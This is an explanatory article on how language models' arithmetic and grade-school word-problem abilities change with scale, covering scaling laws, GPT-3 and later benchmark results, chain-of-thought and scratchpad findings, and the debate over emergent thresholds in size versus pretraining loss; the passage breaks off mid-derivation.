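# How language models acquire multi-step arithmetic and reasoning as training compute and data grow

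## How arithmetic and word problems are used to test language models

Researchers have tested large language models on arithmetic since at least 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. A short program can generate an endless supply of arithmetic problems, each with exactly one right answer, and adding digits makes them harder. School word problems also test reading, since the model has to work out which calculations to do. Small models tend to fail at both kinds of problem and larger ones tend to succeed, although both learn by predicting text and nobody programs the rules of addition into them. Researchers still disagree about how this change happens and whether anyone could have predicted it.

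### Training, loss and compute

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, usually billions of them. In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens. Arithmetic gets no special treatment, so when the text contains "7 + 5 = 12", the model is trained to predict "12" in the same way as any other token.

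The usual measure of progress is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right next token. Over a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it).

A model would have a loss of 0.69 if it gave every correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave each a probability of one tenth. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on real text, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel.

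Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that fall. It usually takes the form of a power law:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the amount of computation, E is the limit below which training cannot reduce the loss, and A and α are fitted constants. Suppose, for example, that α were 0.1. Ten times the computation would then multiply the part of the loss above E by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, and another tenfold increase would reduce what remained of that part by about a fifth. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that fits of this kind hold over a more than ten-million-fold range. The curve is smooth and doesn't show when a model starts getting sums right, which is a large part of why the arithmetic results are puzzling.

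Researchers count computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on the numbers in the network. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 has a simple origin. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so 2 + 4. GPT-3 came in several sizes. For the version with 13 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens,

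C ≈ 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs,

which matches the figure that Wei and colleagues list. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, apply the same rule to Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, and get 2.16 × 10²².

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so the same compute can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its older model Gopher but used about as much compute. Readers of a claim that "larger" models can add therefore need to check whether those models had more parameters, more training text or more compute.

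### Why the problems take several steps

Children learn to add numbers such as 478 and 256 one column at a time, starting with the units. There, 8 + 6 = 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so they write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which makes the answer 734. Each sum is easy, but the tens and hundreds columns each need the carry from the column to their right.

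A language model asked for only the answer to a sum has an extra difficulty, because it writes from left to right and has to commit to the hundreds digit first. This matters little in 478 + 256, where the tens add up to more than ten whatever the units are. In 478 + 226, the tens add up to only 9, so the answer, 704, starts with 7 rather than 6 because 8 + 6 in the units column carries a one. In a longer sum, the first digit can depend on a column much further to the right.

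Tokenisation is a further complication because models split numbers differently. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and any one or two remaining digits form the last token. So 478 is a single token, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, which doesn't match the standard grouping of 1,234,567. Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit its own token, and Gemini 2.5 appears to do the same.

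Word problems chain their steps differently. In an invented example, a school buys 7 boxes of 24 pencils, sets aside 18 pencils for the library, and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pencils does each class get? The school starts with 7 × 24 = 168 pencils, has 168 − 18 = 150 left after the library's share, and gives each class 150 ÷ 6 = 25. Each calculation uses the previous result, so a mistake in the first carries into the others.

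The standard collection of such problems is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. It has about 8,500 problems, which take two to eight steps to solve, according to LLM Reference's *GSM8K*. The test set contains 1,319 of them, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026).

### Prompting and marking

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, just continues text, so a tester has to write an input whose natural continuation is the answer. Few-shot prompting does this by putting a few solved examples before the new problem, without changing the model's parameters. If the examples include their working, the model tends to write out its own working before it answers, and these intermediate steps are called its chain of thought. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set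 of worked sums. When the working in such a dataset is a mechanical record of digits and carries, researchers usually call it a scratchpad.

Most tests use exact-match scoring, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typical procedure for GSM8K, in which a program extracts the last number in the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a reply can get 0 for a slip in the final division, or 1 despite muddled reasoning if its last number happens to be correct.

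Some studies sample several answers to each problem and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@10 of about 65%.

### Adding long numbers

*AI-rithmetic*, from February 2026, uses a simple test. Bie and colleagues at Google drew 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 digit to 100. They gave each pair to a set of well-known models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for just the answer. They marked the replies leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a reply with several numbers if one of them was correct.

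The accuracy of every model that didn't run code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of these models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from sums where it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model in effect adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, the sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a reply that starts with 567900 fits 5555550 + 123456. In a close-carry error, the model misjudges whether to carry from a column that adds up to 9 or 10, as in answering 604 to 478 + 226. Bie and colleagues attribute 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers to these two kinds of error, along with 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's were mostly close-carry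 errors, while the other two models mostly made misalignment errors.

Tokenisation explains some of the misalignment. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, where no short token is left over at the end. But splitting numbers into single digits does not fix the problem, since the models that tokenise this way made more alignment errors overall.

The carry errors look more random. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple probability model in which each borderline column goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n such columns is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a typical 75-digit sum has 15. For a sum of that length, raising p from 1% to 5% lowers the chance of a correct answer from 86% to 46%. The formula fit Gemma 3 27B closely and several other models more loosely, because they made fewer errors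 on the last borderline column than it predicts.

Tests on much shorter sums give some support for this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared three post-training checkpoints on adding numbers of two to six digits. Sums with a carry running through every column were the easiest group, with 96.8–100% accuracy. The hardest, with 65.6–73.8% accuracy, were sums whose digits suggest carries without forming a long chain. The long-chain problems were less varied than ordinary ones, which may have made them easier, but long carries are evidently not what makes sums hard for these models.

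Bie and colleagues thought it unlikely that scaling alone would fix addition. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones do far better. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 20 sums at each of five lengths, with a budget of 32,768 tokens per reply. The set-up describes no calculator or code tool for them. These are the numbers of sums, out of 20, that seven of the models got exactly right in Mohsenvand's comparison:

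| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three models also solved every multiplication in the test, up to 20 digits by 20. Most of Gemini's failures at 1,000 digits were replies that ran out of tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed at that length, they finished well within the token limit but gave wrong answers, and nothing in their replies indicated an error.

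The difference between February and October can't be attributed to better models alone. Mohsenvand ran the leading models at high reasoning effort, which lets them write long working before they answer. Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone and do not report their reasoning settings. Twenty sums is also a small sample, since a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. The table does show that the best models of late 2026 add 100-digit numbers with few if any errors when they can write out their working, and that they start to become less reliable somewhere in the hundreds of digits.

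The bottom two rows are a small example of the pattern that started the debate. Both models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, one with 27 billion parameters and the other with 0.8 billion. The larger model solved 18 of the ten-digit sums and the smaller one solved none, with or without a chain of thought. Yet the smaller model is large enough for column addition. Mohsenvand fine-tuned it to handle one column at a time while ordinary code moved it from column to column, and with this setup it solved every problem in the test. The code kept the steps in order, which the small model seems unable to do unaided.

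Multiplication shows a similar improvement, but the evidence is much weaker. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, asked models for seven products of up to nine digits, five times each. No model solved the nine-digit product in May 2025, but in a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The earlier answer key had a rounding error for the nine-digit product, so the difference on this hardest item is weak evidence of improvement.

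### Grade-school problems

The best models now solve nearly all of GSM8K. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, sorted the test problems by which of Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models could solve them. All three failed on only 35, which puts Opus, the largest, at about 97%. Some of those 35 failures are probably due to flawed problems, since around 5% of GSM8K's problems contain errors or ambiguities. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them. They found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, and GSM8K looks like a clear case for frontier models. It remains useful for small models and for early stages of training, where scores still range upwards from near zero.

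GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may score well on it because they have seen the questions in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests partial memorisation, while the strongest models of the time showed little drop.

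A related concern is that models match the surface features of familiar problems without reasoning. In October 2024, *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that adding one irrelevant clause to problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models. Apple had not released its distracting clauses, so the rerun used new ones, most of which were ambiguous. For example, if a problem mentions that last season's bags held 8 kilograms, a careful reader might wonder whether to use that figure. When the test was limited to the 117 of 945 clauses that were clearly irrelevant, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The two AI models that judged relevance often disagreed, so the selection of those 117 is imperfect, but the loss also disappeared when either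 judge's selection was used. At least for current models, grade-school problems appear to be essentially solved.

These scores don't show how accuracy changed as models grew. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For arithmetic, the dispute is over whether accuracy jumps within a narrow range of scale or rises gradually in a way that some measurements hide, and whether someone with only the smaller models could have predicted when a larger one would succeed. These are separate questions, because an abrupt change can still be easy to predict, as the freezing of water is.

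## The view that arithmetic appears past a threshold of scale

The oldest account of these results is that the jump in scores reflects a real jump in ability. On this view, a language model can't do a given kind of arithmetic until it reaches some scale, and the scores of smaller models don't predict the change. Researchers at OpenAI and Google built the case for this view between 2020 and 2022, starting with GPT-3.

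### GPT-3, size by size

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave every size ten arithmetic tests in plain English, with questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Each test had 2,000 random problems, and only an exactly right answer counted. These are the scores for addition when the prompt began with solved examples, next to the training compute that Wei and colleagues list for each size:

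| Parameters | Layers | Training compute (FLOPs) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 24 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 24 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% |
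| 13 billion | 40 | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 96 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% |

Most of the change comes in the last two rows. Seven of the eight models got fewer than 10% of three-digit sums right, while the largest got about 80%. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose slowly at first, then went from 12% to 56% when the number of parameters roughly doubled. Each test had 2,000 problems, so differences this large can't be due to luck in the choice of problems.

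Subtraction followed the same pattern, and the largest model scored 98.9% on two digits and 94.2% on three. It did much worse on harder problems, solving about a quarter of four-digit sums and differences, about a tenth of five-digit ones, 29.2% of two-digit multiplications, and 21.3% of short combined calculations such as 9 × (7 + 5). The 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10% on all of these harder problems.

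Larger models would also score higher if they had only memorised more sums. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was calculating badly rather than recalling answers. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it would have missed a printed table of sums. Even so, memorised answers are unlikely to explain a score of 80%.

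### What makes an ability emergent

Two years later, Wei and colleagues collected results like these from many research groups under one definition. It covers abilities that small models lack and large models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues compare this to a phase transition in physics, and take the underlying idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about new behaviour in large systems.

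Wei and colleagues treat the ability as unpredictable because small models lack it. If every small model scores close to zero, extrapolating from those scores gives a score close to zero for the large model too, so its success comes as a surprise. This is true of the scores, but other measurements of the small models may have been more informative, as Wei and colleagues' own data on the probability of right answers suggest. A later section discusses those data.

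Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) write in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that academic papers use this definition most often, but they don't think it captures what Anderson meant. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they argue that emergence depends on whether a new and simpler mechanism that explains the behaviour has formed inside the network, and that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The GPT-3 table shows a sharp change in scores, but not whether such a mechanism formed.

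### Where the thresholds lie

Wei and colleagues list the scale at which each ability first appeared. Four of their entries concern arithmetic or word problems:

| Task | Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Word problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
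| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |

LaMDA is a family of Google models. Its two rows give the scale at which a technique starts to help, a slightly different measure from GPT-3's. Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it has no effect on performance, or harms it, in every model below a certain size.

The threshold in this table is the point where a model's score first rises above the floor, and a model can pass it while still performing poorly. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 counts as past the threshold for three-digit sums, though it got more than 90% of them wrong. The same is true of the 175-billion-parameter model on five-digit sums.

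They found a similar curve in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. One of the tests covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and LaMDA both scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose at 2 × 10²² FLOPs. LaMDA's rose at 10²³ FLOPs, five times as much compute, in a model with 68 billion parameters.

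This test, called modified arithmetic, may also measure more than arithmetic. The Russian benchmark MERA has a task of the same name with the same ranges of numbers. In half of its subtasks, an arrow replaces the equals sign and means "add one to the result", and the model must infer this from five examples. If the BIG-Bench version works the same way, a model could add correctly and still fail half the test.

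Results differed on other arithmetic tests in BIG-Bench. Wei and colleagues class several versions of "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly with scale. Performance on another arithmetic task rose sharply at only 1 billion parameters, and no model did better than chance on multi-step arithmetic. A relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, which Wei and colleagues had not expected because arithmetic supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence.

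### Chain of thought and word problems

The best evidence for the threshold view came from word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K benchmark in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on its training problems. Assuming that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, they extrapolated from their results that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

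A few months later, a change of prompt made that forecast look far too pessimistic. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the working for eight example problems and put these in front of each new question. They did no fine-tuning. This is how often models of different sizes solved GSM8K problems with ordinary examples, which give only the answer, and with worked ones:

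| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

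In every family the small models did worse with worked examples, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps and then followed them to a wrong answer. The same examples at least doubled the accuracy of the largest model in each family, and roughly tripled it for GPT-3 and PaLM. A researcher who could only test models below 10 billion parameters would have concluded that the technique was harmful. Extrapolation fails more badly here than it does for the GPT-3 addition scores, because the small models' results suggested the opposite of what happened at scale, whereas the addition scores only gave no sign of the later improvement.

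Wei, Wang and colleagues tested what the written steps contribute by changing them in the examples given to LaMDA 137B. The model scored 14.3% with the original steps, 5.4% when the examples gave only an equation before the answer, 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, and 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the reasoning. The three lower scores are close to its score with no steps. The gains also depended on the problem needing several steps. On a set of one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without written steps.

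"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examined 45 of PaLM 62B's mistakes to see why size matters. The model misunderstood the question in 20, left out a step in 18, and made other kinds of errors in 7. PaLM 540B corrected a good part of each group. One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the wire to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. Calculation errors were a minor problem for PaLM 540B, since having a program redo its arithmetic raised its score by less than two points, to 58.6%. On these problems, the improvement past the threshold seems to have come mainly from better reading and planning.

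### A much lower threshold for scratchpads

Wei and colleagues' list includes a 40-million-parameter model that does eight-digit addition. This task is harder than five-digit addition, but its threshold is about 3,500 times lower in compute. The difference comes from what the model writes and what researchers trained it on.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. Each training example included a scratchpad, with the steps written out before the answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad reads that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, so the answer is 86. The researchers trained a comparison group of models on the same kind of sums with only the answers. The models trained with scratchpads could add once they passed a critical size,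 but the comparison models failed at every size.

The comparison group matters because GPT-3 had neither the written steps nor the special training, so the 3,500-fold gap alone can't tell the two apart. Since the group with training but no steps failed, practice on sums was not enough at these sizes. The steps were necessary. (The exact size is a little uncertain. Wei and colleagues' own list of models gives 57 million parameters for the one trained with 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the 6ND rule agrees with that figure.)

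Training on the steps matters too. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which failed every ten-digit sum in Mohsenvand's test even with a chain of thought, is more than ten times as large as this LaMDA model. The same is true of word problems. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 2.4% of GSM8K when given only worked examples in its prompt. But when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 on worked solutions and let it use a calculator, it solved 20.6%. It solved 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer alone. The threshold near 100 billion parameters therefore applied to picking up step-by-step working from a handful of examples. Much smaller models could already benefit from such working when trained to produce it.

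Nye and colleagues tested models on sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training set. The models that used scratchpads improved steadily with size, while those without scratchpads failed completely.

### Depth as an explanation

Wei and colleagues say that there are few compelling explanations for why a threshold would exist, but they offer one for multi-step reasoning. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A task with *l* sequential steps might therefore need a number of layers proportional to *l*. If so, a model with too few layers would fail however long it trained, and larger models usually have more layers.

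The scratchpad result fits this well. Nye and colleagues point out that a model answering directly has to finish the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. Once it writes down a carry, it can read that carry back as input and use all its layers on the next column. The failure of the dots also fits, because dots give the model extra tokens to compute over but can't pass an intermediate result to the next step.

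GPT-3's scores are harder to reconcile with the depth explanation. Adding two three-digit numbers takes at most three column sums in sequence, and even the smallest GPT-3 has 12 layers. Depth can be the bottleneck only if each column takes many layers, or if most layers are used for other work, such as interpreting the question and splitting up tokens. The table shows a faint sign of a depth effect, since two-digit accuracy stays near 4% across the three models with 24 layers and rises in the deeper ones. But with one solved example in the prompt, accuracy also rises among the 24-layer models, from 0.55% to 4%. No one varied depth alone in these experiments, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

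Wei and colleagues drew another argument for taking scale seriously from Word in Context, a test unrelated to arithmetic that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right. With 62 billion parameters and about as much compute as GPT-3, it still failed, but with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs it scored above chance. So when models fail at arithmetic at one scale, that is poor evidence of a permanent limit, even if their architecture offers a plausible explanation.

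### How firm the thresholds are

The curves behind this view have few points. Each of GPT-3's smaller sizes is less than three times as large as the one before, but the last step, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, is a factor of 13.5. Most of the improvement in three-digit addition occurs in that last step. Accuracy grew about ninefold between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. If it had grown ninefold again with the next doubling in size, a 26-billion-parameter model would have scored 78%, and the transition would have been nearly complete. The transition could just as well have taken until 100 billion parameters. OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion, so the data fit both an abrupt change and a fairly gradual one.

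The horizontal axis adds to the impression of a jump. Researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor. On such a graph, the rise between GPT-3's two largest models takes up about a third of the width. On an ordinary scale, the seven smaller models would occupy the first 7% and the rise would take up the rest. Both graphs are accurate, but "sudden" here means within roughly a tenfold increase in compute, which makes training much more expensive.

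Each point also usually represents a single trained model. Wei, Wang and colleagues averaged LaMDA's results over five random seeds, but those seeds only shuffled the order of the examples in the prompt. The averages therefore don't show whether a second LaMDA, trained from a different starting point, would have crossed the threshold at the same size.

The prompt can greatly change a model's score. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 15% of two-digit sums with no examples in the prompt, 73% with one, and 56% with many. For smaller models, these differences determine whether a model appears to have passed the threshold.

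A more serious problem is that different model families reach the threshold at different parameter counts and amounts of training compute. PaLM 62B had less than half of LaMDA 137B's parameters and about half its training compute, but with a chain of thought it solved twice as many GSM8K problems. Something else about PaLM must have helped, and Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into digits, among other possibilities. They also found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Their own statement of the view allows for this, because they write that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, that better data may lower it, and that they don't claim any particular scale is necessary.

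The thresholds have since fallen a long way, at least when measured in parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested several base models on simple sums. Llama 3 8B got every addition and subtraction right, and OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored between 98.5% and 99.5%. The GPT-3 model closest to them in size had solved 12% of two-digit additions and under 1% of three-digit ones. Part of the improvement comes from extra training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which for the 8-billion-parameter model comes to roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. That is more than twice what the largest GPT-3 used, so Llama 3 8B is above the old threshold when measured in compute.

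By December 2023, small models had caught up with the much larger models of 2022 on word problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) started from Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that already solved 44.6% of GSM8K. The GPT-3 model of that size had solved at most 2.4%. Fine-tuning on synthetic problems in the style of the benchmark raised the score to 68.2%, above PaLM 540B's. Adding a second model to choose among candidate answers raised it to 81.5%, above the level that had seemed to require 10¹⁶ parameters. The synthetic solutions are short Python programs, so the model sets up the calculation and a computer carries it out.

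Within a single family of models, a large gap between sizes can remain, as the two Qwen3.5 models showed on ten-digit addition.

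## The view that the threshold lies in pretraining loss, not model size

PaLM 62B's lead over the larger LaMDA 137B shows that neither parameter count nor training compute is enough to tell whether a model is past the threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed pretraining loss as a better guide in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They argue that an ability appears once the loss falls below a certain value, and that it makes little difference whether a large model reached that loss on a little text or a small model on a lot.

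### How parameters and data substitute for each other

The simplest scaling law has compute as its only input. A more detailed version, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, separates parameters from data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each seen once. The middle term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from having too little text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to models with 14 to 600 million parameters. They got E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. These constants are uncertain (the 95% interval for A runs from 90 to 676), but they will do for an example. With them, the formula predicts a loss of about 3.11 for all three of these models:

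| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 5 billion | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 200 million | 7.5 billion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 million | 14 billion | 1.12 | 0.64 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Reaching a loss of 3.11 with 200 million parameters instead of 400 million requires 50% more text, and halving the model again to 100 million requires nearly twice as much text as at 200 million. A model with fewer than about 20 million parameters could never reach that loss, however much text it was trained on, because the size term alone would keep its loss higher.

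Compute alone doesn't determine the loss either. The compute used to train the 400-million-parameter model could instead train the 100-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 3.01.

Another problem with counting tokens is that a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. Qin and colleagues count each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one, and the fraction shrinks as the repeats add up. By their fit, if a 600-million-parameter model has 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repeating them can add at most the equivalent of about four times as much new text, however long the model trains. Two models with the same size and token count can therefore have learned quite different amounts. The main argument for using loss is that it reflects this difference.

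### More than 30 models on one corpus

Du and colleagues trained all their models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and basic architecture. The three models trained longest had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The first two were trained on 3 trillion tokens each, and the third on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved and tested a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

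The 12 tests covered six kinds of task in English and Chinese: recalling facts, reading comprehension, choosing a plausible continuation, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and word problems. The word problems came from GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it. The prompts included worked examples, and only an exactly right final answer counted.

It isn't obvious that pretraining loss should predict any of these scores. The probability a model assigns to a right answer is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer. Pretraining loss is instead an average over all tokens in all documents, most of which have nothing to do with arithmetic. A model could lower this average by predicting news articles better, without improving at arithmetic.

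Scores followed the loss closely. When Du and colleagues plotted score against loss, the points from the three long runs fell on a single curve for each test, with little visible difference between model sizes. The smaller models, each trained on its own full schedule, also fell mostly on one curve. When score was plotted against compute, most tests showed a separate curve for each size.

On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start of training as the loss fell. The other four were GSM8K, its Chinese translation, and two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. On these, scores at all three model sizes stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed. A model with less than a hundredth of the largest GPT-3's parameters could begin to solve word problems after training on ten times as much text.

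These are the correlations between score and loss for four of the tests:

| Test | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| GSM8K in Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |
| MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 |

A Spearman correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score, and a Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that the points lay on a straight line. Both correlations are close to −1 for TriviaQA. GSM8K's Pearson correlation is weaker, which is consistent with scores that stay flat at first and then rise as loss falls.

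GSM8K's Spearman correlation is surprisingly close to the −0.977 for RACE, a reading test on which scores improved from the beginning. If GSM8K scores above a loss of 2.2 were pure noise, their order in that range would be scrambled, as seems to have happened with MMLU. The correlation therefore suggests that GSM8K accuracy was already rising before the threshold, by amounts too small to stand out on a graph.

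The threshold value of 2.2 also rests on only three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four threshold tests. Du and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two other families, Meta's LLaMA and the open Pythia models. Models of different sizes again fell mostly on one curve, except for LLaMA 65B early in its training. But the largest Pythia model never beat chance on GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints or its GSM8K curves, so neither family provided a test of the threshold.

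### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold and guessing counts as zero, the score is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as the loss L falls. From this they derive the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues had reported. When every model trains on the same number of tokens, the loss depends only on size:

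L(N) = L∞ + (N0 / N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of text, and N0 and α are fitted constants. (This is the Chinchilla law with the data term folded into L∞.) A model is exactly at the threshold when L(N) = η, so

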